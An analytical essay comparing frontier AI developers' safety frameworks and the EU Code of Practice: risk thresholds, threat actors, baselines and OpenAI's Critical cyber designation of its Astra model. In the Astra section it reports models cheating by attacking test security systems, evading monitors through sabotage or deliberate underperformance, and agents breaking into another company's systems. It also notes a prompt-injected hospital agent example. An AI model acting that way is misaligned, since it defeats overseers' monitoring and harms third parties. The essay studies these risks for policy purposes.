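Anthropic does cover cyber offence in its Frontier Compliance Framework, which it published to meet SB 53's requirement for a public framework. The framework's list of risks differs from the one in Anthropic's own policy partly because Anthropic wants the policy to stay focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important, and deals with additional legal requirements elsewhere. The policy is therefore an incomplete guide to the company's threat models. The extortionists, spies and ransomware sellers in Anthropic's misuse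 reports are all cyber attackers, so a reader looking for the company's commitments about them has to start with the compliance framework.

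## OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Shanghai AI Laboratory

Unlike Anthropic's, OpenAI's main safety policy, the April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, has thresholds for cyberattacks. OpenAI was still using the framework in September 2026, when it decided that its new model, GPT-6 Astra, had crossed the higher of the two thresholds. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) had already called for an approach that "builds on and extends beyond" the framework. In November, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a model now also has to pass one safety review before employees can use it for practical work and another before public release.

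Google DeepMind has issued four versions of its framework since May 2024, most recently version 3.1 in April 2026. That same month, Meta replaced its *Frontier AI Framework*, which METR had surveyed in December 2025, with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. Meta described the new framework as "significantly updated and more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). The earlier framework still matters because it started from outcomes instead of capabilities, and because OpenAI borrowed from it.

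### How OpenAI chooses the risks it tracks

OpenAI sets thresholds only for its Tracked Categories, which are biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A risk has to meet five criteria, which OpenAI based partly on Meta's:

1. It is plausible, meaning that OpenAI can identify a pathway by which frontier AI would lead to the harm.
2. It is measurable with tests of what a model can do.
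3. It is severe.
4. It is "net new", meaning that the same actor couldn't have caused the same harm, at the same scale and cost, with the tools of about 2021.
5. It is "instantaneous or irremediable", so people would feel the harm at once or have no practical way to undo it.

OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An attack that killed 500 people and did little other damage would fall below this threshold. OpenAI says its other safety measures cover many smaller harms, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get enough attention.

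OpenAI sets a much lower minimum for harm in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it uses for legal purposes, than in its *Preparedness Framework*. The legal framework includes risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident, so an attack that killed 500 people would count. But the capability levels for biological weapons are almost word for word the same in both documents, and those for cyberattacks are very similar. The lower minimum therefore brings more harms into the legal framework without requiring OpenAI to add safeguards at a lower level of capability.

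The "net new" criterion depends on the actor as well as the harm. A state with its own laboratories could already make a biological weapon in 2021, so the same weapon made by that state at the same cost doesn't count as net new. It would count if three students could make it with a model's help.

The measurability criterion depends on what OpenAI can test, so a grave risk can fail it. Nuclear and radiological weapons are now only a Research Category, for areas that OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. OpenAI gives two main reasons: an attacker would need fissile material and specialised equipment, and nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. The need for material and equipment suggests that a model adds little risk. The limits on study suggest only that OpenAI can't tell how much risk a model adds, and they would also apply to a model that added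 a great deal.

### The High and Critical levels

Each Tracked Category has two thresholds. At High, a model significantly increases the risk of severe harm by an existing route, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At Critical, a model creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent", and OpenAI must also have adequate safeguards during development. The self-improvement thresholds concern how much a model speeds up AI research and involve no human threat actor. The other four thresholds are as follows.

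| Threshold | Threat actor | Misuse mechanism | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical, High | A "novice" with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance", compared with the tools of 2021 | More frequent terrorist attacks with known weapons |
| Biological and chemical, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model does the work itself | "Enable" the expert to develop a novel threat, or complete the engineering or synthesis without human intervention | Possibly millions of deaths |
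| Cyber, High | None named | "Removes existing bottlenecks" to attacking on a large scale | Many more automated attacks, which may outpace defenders |
| Cyber, Critical | None named | Find and exploit zero-days in "many hardened real-world critical systems", or plan and carry out novel attacks given only a goal | Catastrophe from "unilateral actors" who hack military or industrial systems |

OpenAI's High threshold for biology describes almost the same novice as Anthropic's CB-1, but it specifies a 2021 baseline for measuring the model's help. That baseline predates ChatGPT, so OpenAI can't excuse a new model by arguing that older chatbots already gave the same help. However, OpenAI doesn't quantify "meaningful" help, so the term is as open to dispute as "significant" help in other frameworks.

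At OpenAI's Critical level, the expert may be a single person, whereas Anthropic's CB-2 assumes a well-resourced team. OpenAI also doesn't require the model to replace anyone. The model that cut a leading virologist's work on a new virus from six years to two might not have counted under CB-2. It is more likely to count under OpenAI's wording, although OpenAI could argue that the model hasn't "enabled" something the virologist would eventually have done anyway.

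OpenAI's thresholds, like Anthropic's, do not cover a model that only speeds up experienced virologists working on a known pathogen, unless it can do the whole job itself. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI reserves the lowest of three tiers for models that give experts "minor uplift" or lower the barriers they face.

The cyber thresholds don't specify a threat actor, so an assessor only has to decide whether the model can automate attacks on well-defended targets, not whether a gang or a state would use it. OpenAI adds an actor in the legal framework, whose middle tier refers to uplift for "small organizations". Read strictly, that wording might exclude a model that helped only the largest intelligence agencies.

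A threshold that doesn't specify a human attacker can also cover loss of control. OpenAI plans separate safeguards against malicious users, who get the model to cause harm, and against a misaligned model, which causes harm on its own. At the High level, only the cyber threshold requires safeguards against misalignment, and only for large-scale use inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an early review, gives this as one reason to worry about where OpenAI set the cyber thresholds. The reviewer praises the framework's clearer structure but considers its ideas for safeguards against misalignment inadequate, and objects that OpenAI never says how sure it must be that its safeguards work. OpenAI's standard is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which leaves OpenAI to judge whether they do.

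OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group advises the company's leaders on whether a model has crossed a threshold, and they can accept or reject its recommendation. The group starts with automated tests meant to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. It can then ask for slower work, such as expert testing or laboratory studies. OpenAI treats the results as a lower bound on what the model can do, because attackers may later find better ways to use it.

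### How Astra came to be Critical

OpenAI first treated one of its models as High for cybersecurity in February 2026. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, which was still in development. By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, which none of its earlier models had met in any category.

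OpenAI reported that Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. But some of the answers might have been in Astra's training data, and the Critical threshold concerns unknown flaws. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws recently disclosed in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws (zero-days).

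Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. In the browser, Astra combined previously unknown flaws so that opening a single file let it run commands on the computer, outside the barrier meant to contain web pages. In the operating system, it started with an ordinary user's rights and gained full control.

Taken literally, the threshold requires more than this, because it refers to "many" critical systems and to zero-days "of all severity levels", while OpenAI described successes against a few widely used products. The designation therefore depended partly on judgement about what Astra could do elsewhere, which the framework allows. The decision was still reasonable, because browsers and operating systems are among the software that defenders work hardest to secure, and a model that can break them can probably break much of the software in a hospital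 or a factory. Wrongly designating Astra would also have done less harm than wrongly clearing it, since the first would mainly have delayed OpenAI and frustrated its customers, while the second could have put an attacker's tool on general sale.

The consequences were less strict than the framework suggests. In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that if a model reached Critical, it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard. The 2025 text sets out only a High standard, and OpenAI expected to update it before any model reached Critical. In August OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet new security controls, but continued smaller-scale training that did. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, four days before it designated Astra, and released the model on 3 September.

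OpenAI can argue that it had worked out the new safeguards by then, and that on 7 August it had only failed to rule out Critical. It also did carry out the pauses, which followed a separate incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. But outsiders have no published Critical standard to compare the safeguards against. OpenAI decided when the halt applied, what would end it and whether it had done enough.

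To limit misuse, OpenAI relied on refusals, filters and restricted access. It reported that Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of attempts to get round its cyber restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for Sol. An attacker who made five independent attempts would get past Astra's refusals at least once about 36 per cent of the time, and past Sol's about 93 per cent. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and the attacker would also have to evade the filters. Only a small group of testers initially got access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work unrelated to cybersecurity.

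The evidence on misalignment is mixed. OpenAI gave both models very difficult hacking tasks and let them see a way to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on the day of release, reports that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than Sol's. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could sometimes sabotage a task or deliberately underperform without detection. This weakens one of the safeguards OpenAI depends on for this pathway and makes the capability tests less reliable.

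### Google DeepMind and the actor's resources

Google DeepMind's thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, are the points at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds protections. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent summary, the company gives each threshold a recommended level of security and an approach to reducing the risk. The current version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has misuse levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. A separate part covers automated AI research and misalignment.

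Google DeepMind describes the actor for the weapons level by resources. Version 2.0 of its framework referred to someone with few resources, and version 3.0 (September 2025) widened this to actors with low to medium resources. In version 3.0, the mechanism was uplift in a set of reference scenarios, and the harm was additional expected harm at a severe scale. The cyber level used similar terms for harm but specified no actor.

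Google DeepMind's wording refers to an actor's resources and OpenAI's to skill, so the two can cover different people. A trained virologist working alone in a rented garage with £2,000 seems to fit Google DeepMind's wording, but she is too well trained to be OpenAI's novice. A wealthy man who has taken only a first-year chemistry course fits OpenAI's wording and may fall outside Google DeepMind's. Both companies would presumably worry about both people, and their filters would probably treat the two alike. The difference matters when a company chooses participants for an uplift study, because a model might help one type of person much more than the other.

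"Expected" harm also depends on the probability of an attack, which OpenAI leaves out of its High threshold for biology. Suppose a model raises the yearly chance of an attack that would kill 10,000 people from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000. The attack is severe, but the model adds only two expected deaths a year. The model could cross the threshold if "severe scale" describes the attack, but not if it describes the added expected harm. Google DeepMind would need to say which it means before outsiders could check its decisions.

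### Persuasion and harmful manipulation

In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked risks in its framework, where it had appeared in the first version in 2023. Google DeepMind added a related risk, harmful manipulation, to its own framework in September 2025.

OpenAI gave two reasons for removing persuasion. Its framework covers only risks that meet its definition of severe harm, and it said persuasion doesn't fit the criteria. It also believes that many of the problems need solutions across society, such as ways to show where content came from. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead restrict political campaigning and lobbying through its terms of service and look for violations after release.

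The first reason is convincing for ordinary influence operations. False stories about an election may do great damage, but usually over months, and other people can answer them. The reason is much weaker for the most extreme cases. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that the 2023 Critical threshold described a model that could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interests. Whoever controlled such a model could get past most safeguards that depend on people, including the guards at a pathogen store, and it is hard to see how that would not cause severe harm. OpenAI might doubt that a model this persuasive is plausible, but it didn't give that as a reason.

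thezvi also quotes an assessment by o3, one of OpenAI's own models, which recommended restoring persuasion at least as a Research Category. OpenAI created that group for risks that don't yet meet its criteria, and used it for nuclear weapons. A Research Category would have committed OpenAI to developing its threat models for persuasion without requiring any new safeguards.

OpenAI brought persuasion back into its documents in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which has to meet the EU Code, lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk and includes election interference in the definition. OpenAI calls its approach to this risk "exploratory" and sets no capability tiers for it. It prefers to monitor for misuse after release rather than test for it beforehand.

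Google DeepMind's level is also exploratory, but the company tests for it. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the level's definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts". The definition specifies a mechanism and a setting, but no particular threat actor.

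Google DeepMind (2026) describes how it tests models for manipulation with human participants. Researchers first record each person's attitude to a subject. They then randomly assign people to non-AI material, a model, or a model explicitly set up to steer them, and measure their attitudes and behaviour afterwards. The results show how effective a model is at manipulation and how readily it produces manipulative output. This is an uplift study with an explicit baseline, so OpenAI can't easily maintain that pre-release evaluations have nothing to offer. Google DeepMind can measure the mechanism, but it still lacks good evidence that the mechanism leads to severe harm. An experiment in which people change their minds about an investment or a policy doesn't show that the same model could swing an election or cause a bank run.

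### Meta's catastrophic outcomes

In its original framework, Meta first listed outcomes it considered catastrophic, then wrote threat scenarios that each described a way to cause one of them. Finally, it asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" someone to carry out a scenario.

The cyber outcomes included the automated takeover of a well-protected company network and widespread economic damage from large-scale scams. The actors in the biological and chemical outcomes were identified by skill, beginning with people of low or moderate skill who obtain known weapons. In this design, the scenario contains most of the detail about the actor and the steps, and the threshold depends only on whether the scenario has become possible.

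Meta's framework sorted models into three groups. If a model uniquely enabled a threat scenario and Meta couldn't reduce the risk, Meta would stop development. If a model gave significant uplift but didn't uniquely enable any scenario, Meta wouldn't release it until it had reduced the risk. Meta could release other models.

Meta says its new framework also defines threat models, evaluation methods and thresholds for deployment. When it applied the framework to its Muse Spark model, it tested the model before and after adding safeguards. Comparing the two sets of results lets a developer distinguish what a model can do from what users can get it to do once safeguards are in place.

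### Shanghai's three-part analysis, and three other companies

Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI organise their threat models around three elements, an approach they call E-T-C analysis: the deployment environment, the threat source and the enabling capability. "Threat source" is broader than "threat actor" because it can include the model itself. The enabling capability corresponds to part of the misuse mechanism. The deployment environment has no direct equivalent in OpenAI's thresholds, though OpenAI considers it when choosing safeguards.

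A hospital might use the same model as a chatbot that answers staff questions or as an agent with an administrator's password to the records system. The model's capabilities are the same in both uses, but a single malicious instruction hidden in an email could make the agent lock every record. A threshold based only on capability gives the same result for both uses, whereas E-T-C analysis can distinguish them. This advantage largely disappears once a developer publishes a model's weights, because anyone can then choose the environment.

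The framework combines this analysis with two kinds of threshold. A red line marks a level of risk the laboratory considers intolerable, and a yellow line is an early warning. A model below the yellow line is in the green zone and suitable for routine use. A model between the lines needs stronger protections and controlled deployment. If a model crosses the red line, the developer should suspend its development or deployment.

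The laboratory's technical report, released with the framework in July 2025, found that none of the models tested had crossed a red line. Most were in the yellow zone for persuasion and manipulation, the category OpenAI had dropped three months earlier. The two decisions are compatible because a yellow line is only a warning and OpenAI was looking for harm on a much larger scale. The tested models are now well out of date, so the results provide little evidence about current ones.

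Other companies differ from these four mainly in what they measure. xAI's August 2025 framework limited its finished system to answering fewer than one in twenty restricted questions about biological and chemical weapons. This tests the safeguards rather than the model's underlying ability. Microsoft rates a model's risk in each area from low to critical and includes advanced autonomy alongside weapons and cyberattacks. A model reaches Amazon's weapons threshold only if it lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon, which is a more demanding condition than OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance.

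### Starting from a capability or from an outcome

OpenAI could designate Astra without knowing who would attack whom, which is the main advantage of starting from a capability. If a model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software, a developer has reason to restrict it even if nobody has yet thought of the worst use. An analyst who starts from outcomes might write scenarios about hospital records and never consider the pumps that deliver drugs to patients, but a capability threshold would still cover a model that could take over the pumps.

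A capability threshold can miss serious harms that require no impressive ability. Suppose a model phones hospital help desks, pretends to be a doctor and asks for a new password. If one call in 200 succeeds, the model can make 10,000 calls in a night and get about 50 passwords. A developer that tests only for clever exploits would miss this. An analyst would be more likely to think of phone calls if they started with the harm, such as forty hospitals losing their records, and then asked how an attacker might get in. OpenAI's High threshold could still apply if the model automated the rest of the attack, but only if someone thought to test for it.

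An outcome-first analysis can also miss small amounts of help spread across many scenarios. If a model makes the same step easier in fifty scenarios without making any of them possible, each assessment might find nothing serious, even though the total number of attacks could rise. A single capability test of that step would show the improvement, and the developer would then have to decide how much it matters.

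The two designs overlap in practice. Meta's original list of catastrophic outcomes included the automated discovery and exploitation of zero-days in popular software, which is a capability rather than an outcome. Astra would have been a serious candidate for concern under that entry. OpenAI pairs each capability with a severe harm, and its criteria require a pathway between them. The Frontier Model Forum's advice to work in both directions is sound, but a developer still has to choose whether capabilities or outcomes trigger its safeguards. Capability is the better trigger for cyberattacks, because methods change quickly and many attackers can use the same capability. Outcomes are more useful for checking whether the list of capabilities is complete.

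The verb matters as much as the starting point. The hypothetical cases below apply OpenAI's "meaningful" assistance and Meta's "uniquely enable" standards to the same attacker.

| Chance of success with no AI model | With a rival's model | With the new model | Is the help "meaningful"? | Does the new model "uniquely enable" the attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 10% | Yes | Yes |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | Yes | Doubtful, because he might have succeeded anyway |
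| 0% | 10% | 10% | Yes | No, if existing models count |

"Enable" means to make something possible, so it can exclude a model that only makes success five times as likely. That model would still fall into Meta's middle group, so Meta would not release it. If two companies release equally dangerous models in the same week, "uniquely" could exclude both, because each company could say that the other's model already enables the attack. Meta could avoid this by comparing its models with the tools available before modern AI, as it did when deciding which outcomes were new enough to list.

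OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline keeps competitors' releases from moving its risk thresholds, but those releases can affect the safeguards it requires. OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable protections. It must first judge that the change wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. This rule is narrower than Fortune's report that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one.

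Those conditions make the comparison visible, whereas with the word "uniquely" it can be part of the assessment without anyone outside noticing. They don't prevent the gradual decline that Williams and colleagues describe, because a third company with a similar rule could settle at a level between OpenAI's and the rival's.

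## The EU Code of Practice: risk scenarios and risk modelling

The safety and security chapter of the EU Code of Practice sets out a procedure by which each developer writes its own thresholds and justifies them to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Code itself has no equivalent of Anthropic's CB-1 or OpenAI's High. A developer that signs the Code must complete the whole procedure, at a minimum, before it puts a model on the market.

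### From a list of risks to a decision

Under Measure 2.1, a developer must list the systemic risks its model could pose. Every list must include the four that Samwald and colleagues call the specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other systemic risks among those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, taking account of incidents and near misses involving similar models. Stelling and colleagues found almost no commitments of this kind in most companies' own frameworks.

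Measure 2.2 is a single sentence requiring "appropriate" risk scenarios for each risk on the list. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), from ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, describes their purpose as anticipating how the risks could arise in real-world settings. For cyber offence, one scenario might be that three criminals with an ordinary subscription and no experience of hospital systems use the model to lock the records of forty hospitals in a weekend.

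Measure 3.3 requires developers to turn the scenario into a pathway, which for the gang could be the four steps from getting into the network to preventing the hospital from restoring its records. Developers must use "state-of-the-art" methods, which the glossary defines as going beyond best practice, so they can't just copy what other companies do. But even the most advanced methods may be weak, as existing numerical estimates of cyber risk show.

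The developer uses two kinds of evidence to model the pathway. One is information that doesn't depend on the model, such as incident records, expert interviews and analyses of what competing models can do. The other is tests of the model itself, which must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour.

Measure 3.4 then requires an estimate of the probability and severity of the harm, in words or numbers. OpenAI can rate a model High for biology without estimating how many people would attempt an attack, but it has to give the AI Office some estimate of the probability of harm.

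Measure 4.1 covers the thresholds, which Samwald and colleagues call systemic risk tiers. A developer must define them by what a model can do, although it may add other measures such as risk estimates. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. For the hospital scenario, a tier might be the ability to write software that locks records before staff notice. The developer must also forecast when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached.

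To judge whether the risk is acceptable, the developer adds a safety margin to allow for errors in its tests, later improvements in the model and the possibility that attackers might defeat its safeguards. It has to justify its conclusion for each risk and for all of them together. Considering them together matters because small risks add up. If ten independent risks each had a 1-in-100 chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster would be almost 1 in 10.

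Under Measure 4.2, the developer may continue to develop, sell or use the model only if the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it has to restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. As written, this is firmer than the pledges to pause that several companies have weakened, but the developer also writes the criteria for acceptable risk.

### Where the actor, the mechanism and the harm appear

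The chapter contains all three parts of a threat model, but in different places.

| Part | Where it appears | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Threat actor: someone who misuses the model | Appendix 1.3.3 | The "number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors", as one possible source of risk |
| | Appendix 3.2 | Testers must match the abilities of the misuse actors in the scenario |
| Threat actor: someone who steals the weights | Measure 6.1 | A Security Goal that specifies the thieves the developer intends to stop |
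| Misuse mechanism | Measure 3.3 and Appendix 1.4 | The pathway, and the kinds of help that count for each specified risk |
| Minimum harm | AI Act, Article 3(65) | "Significant impact" on the EU market; no figure |
| Baseline | Nowhere | None stated |

The chapter describes actors who might steal a model in much more detail than actors who might misuse one. A Security Goal has to cover at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary defines the latter as operations by roughly ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the target. These professionals already have major attack infrastructure but no access to the company. This definition is close to RAND's OC3. For misuse, the chapter gives no team size, budget or level of training, so the developer chooses the actor when it writes the scenario.

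The difference has a reasonable explanation. Thieves want the same weights whatever they plan to do with them, so one description of thieves can serve for every risk, while a person who might spread a pathogen has little in common with one who might rig an election. Still, the Security Goal shows that the drafters could describe an actor precisely when they wanted to. They were less precise about states that steal weights. A developer must add "other expected threat actors" in line with its models' abilities, but it decides when a model is capable enough that these include an intelligence agency. Developers don't need a Security Goal for a model that is less capable than one anyone can download.

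The Code takes its definition of harm from the AI Act. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to "high-impact capabilities", has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the businesses and users that depend on a model. The impact can be significant because of the models' reach or because of harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

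The definition sets no threshold for deaths or financial losses, so it hardly matters whether the earlier campaign, with two deaths at each of forty hospitals, was one incident or forty. The spread from hospital to hospital also counts towards the risk being systemic. But without a threshold, two developers could disagree about whether 80 deaths are "significant" and neither would clearly be wrong.

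The Act defines "high-impact" capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models, so an ability that counts today might no longer count in three years, even if it is just as dangerous. This resembles the problem with using the best existing model as a baseline. Samwald and colleagues avoid much of this problem by putting the four specified risks on every developer's list.

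The Code also covers smaller harms through its rules on reporting serious incidents. A developer must report even a single death within ten days of learning that its model led to it, directly or indirectly. The deadline is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure such as a power grid. One death doesn't make a risk systemic, but the developer has to consider the incident the next time it lists its risks.

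### The four specified risks

| Risk | Threat actor | Misuse mechanism or other cause | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | "Malicious actors"; nobody in an accident | Lower barriers to entry, or greater potential impact, at any stage from design to use | Attacks or accidents |
| Loss of control | No human actor | Misalignment, deception, self-replication and similar causes | People can't "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" |
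| Cyber offence | "Malicious actors" | Lower barriers to entry, or greater potential impact, for example by automating the search for flaws | "Large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks" |
| Harmful manipulation | None named | Persuasion, deception or personalised targeting | Distorted beliefs or behaviour among large populations or "high-stakes decision-makers" |

The entries for weapons and cyber offence share two tests. A model meets the barrier test if it makes it significantly easier for malicious people to mount an attack, and the impact test if it significantly increases the damage they could do. The model used by the gang of three meets the barrier test because the gang could not get into a hospital's network without it. An experienced gang that already attacks one hospital a month faces no such barrier, but a model that let it attack forty at once would meet the impact test. The Code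 therefore covers skilled attackers as well as novices, who are the focus of most company thresholds.

Some help from a model seems to meet neither test. In the earlier example of a state weapons programme, a model raised the chance of success from 50 to 55 per cent. The programme had already overcome the barriers to entry, and its weapon would be no deadlier with the model's help. A developer that treated the two tests as the whole definition could leave this case out.

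That reading would be wrong because both entries introduce the tests with "This includes", and according to the glossary, "including" and its variants introduce a minimum, not a complete list. The general wording, "risks from enabling" attacks, still applies. A developer would have to argue that a five-point improvement doesn't "enable" anything, the same dispute that arises over OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology.

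Both tests depend on the word "significantly", and the chapter doesn't specify what to compare the model with. OpenAI's baseline for its High threshold is the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's baseline for CB-2 is the AI models available in 2023. A signatory could instead compare its model with whatever is already on sale, but that baseline would shift as new products came out.

The weapons entry is broader than the main company policies. It includes nuclear and radiological weapons, which OpenAI treats only as a Research Category and Anthropic has removed from its thresholds. Both companies have signed the Code, so they must consider these weapons when they assess the risk, although they don't need a separate tier for each type. The entry also covers accidents, such as a student infecting his classmates after following a model's advice.

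The cyber entry covers only attacks that are both large-scale and sophisticated. If a model phones hospital help desks 10,000 times in a night to ask for passwords, the attack is large-scale but not sophisticated. The developer might still have to list it as a risk to a critical sector, but it would not be one of the four specified risks. Tiers are compulsory only for those four. For any other risk, a developer may use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

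The entry for loss of control mentions no injury or damage. Taken alone, it would cover a model that only played chess but that nobody could switch off. Samwald and colleagues say that when in doubt, developers should interpret the list in light of the probability and severity of harm, which would exclude the chess model. The possible causes include tendencies as well as abilities, so a developer has to assess what its model is inclined to do as well as what it could do if asked.

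The entry on harmful manipulation is unusual because it describes the victims and not the attacker. The manipulator could be a foreign government, a fraudster or the company that runs the chatbot. The victims must be numerous or important, so a model that persuaded one central banker to make a disastrous decision could qualify.

Because manipulation is a specified risk, every signatory has to set capability tiers for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has none and describes the company's approach as exploratory, which on its face falls short of Measure 4.1. However, the published document is only a summary, and the full version, which OpenAI has to give the AI Office, might contain them.

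### What a scenario decides later

The choice of actor in a scenario affects how hard the developer has to test. Appendix 3.2 requires testers to at least match the scenario's misuse actors at elicitation, the technical work of getting a model to show everything it can do. For the gang of three, that might mean clever prompts and ordinary hacking software. If the scenario involves an intelligence agency that has stolen the weights, testers might have to retrain the model to remove its refusals.

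Appendix 3.2 requires state-of-the-art elicitation whatever the scenario, so a developer can't avoid thorough testing by assuming weak attackers. But the scenario is likely to influence which tools the testers build and which tasks they try. If every scenario involves a novice, testers might never check whether the model saves time for an expert.

Scenarios also help to decide whether a model needs the full set of checks. Under Appendix 2.2, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, called the reference model, if it meets three conditions:

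1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario for the new model.
2. The new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially add to the risk.
3. The developer knows of no other difference that could materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies for a given risk doesn't need independent outside evaluation for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk on the list, the developer can also skip the six-monthly updates to its report to the AI Office. A model that was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can serve as the reference model without having gone through the procedure itself, if the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable.

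The first condition is easier to meet when scenarios are vague. Suppose the reference model's only cyber scenario is "criminals use the model to attack a hospital". An attack that uses a new model's ability to hold a convincing phone conversation also fits that description, so the developer can say that it foresees nothing materially different. If the original scenario had specified that the criminals get in through a flaw in the hospital's software, an attack by phone would clearly be new. The new model might still fail one of the other two conditions, but only if a benchmark measures phone fraud or someone at the company recognises the danger.

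### How many scenarios, and in what detail

Measure 2.2 lets the developer decide how many scenarios to write and how detailed to make them, provided both are appropriate. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. The developer therefore has a reason to write scenarios but cannot tell from this definition when it has written enough.

The chapter's recitals, which set out its principles, support this openness. Samwald and colleagues say that scrutiny and documentation should be proportionate to the risk, that finding the best methods for making these models safe is still an "evolving challenge", and that the pace of AI development makes it important to interpret the measures by their purpose. A company could also meet a fixed number of scenarios without doing any useful work. If it owed the AI Office ten cyber scenarios, it could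 write one about an attack on a hospital and submit nine copies with only the hospital's name changed. And a compulsory list written in early 2025 might well have omitted a model that breaks into another company during a test, which has since happened at several developers.

The main objection is that the developer makes every important choice. It writes the scenarios, derives the tiers from them and decides what risk is acceptable. If its scenarios leave out attacks by phone, nobody models that pathway, estimates its probability or sets a tier for it. Outsiders may never notice the omission, because the developer has to publish only summaries, and only when publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

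The AI Office can assess the risk modelling better than the public can, because it receives each developer's report on a model, normally without redactions. The report must describe the results of the risk modelling and justify the decision to proceed. If an official finds only one vague paragraph on cyber offence, they can object that it isn't appropriate, but the developer can disagree, and the Code's text gives the official little support.

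Leaving the number of scenarios open is easier to justify than leaving their content open, because the right number depends on the model, while any useful scenario has an actor, a series of steps and a harm. A developer can usually also say which obvious alternatives it left out and why. The AI Office could ask for these four things without fixing the number of scenarios or publishing anything that would help an attacker. This would also make it harder for a developer to pass the "similarly safe" comparison with a vague description.

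### Signatories, taskforce and enforcement

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Most signatories probably have no duties under that chapter, which applies only to the few providers of the most advanced models. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, and the Commission has promised closer checks on companies that don't sign, according to *AI Act*, a commentary by the law firm UGGC Avocats. Meta must therefore show in another way that it complies with the AI Act.

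Signatories meet the AI Office in a taskforce to discuss how to apply the Code. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that, at the meeting of 17 July 2026, the AI Office explained how studying how a model is used after release can improve risk assessments. Anthropic's misuse reports are an example of what such study can find.

The meeting also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a developer go ahead with more capable models because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. OpenAI's rule about adjusting its safeguards is similar. The AI Office said developers should use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* adds that the Office attached strict requirements for evidence and procedure. These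 conditions limit one way competitors could lower each other's standards, but they don't settle which baseline a developer should use to decide whether its model "significantly" lowers a barrier.

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only a year later, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, reports that developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55, the part of the Act that the safety chapter implements.

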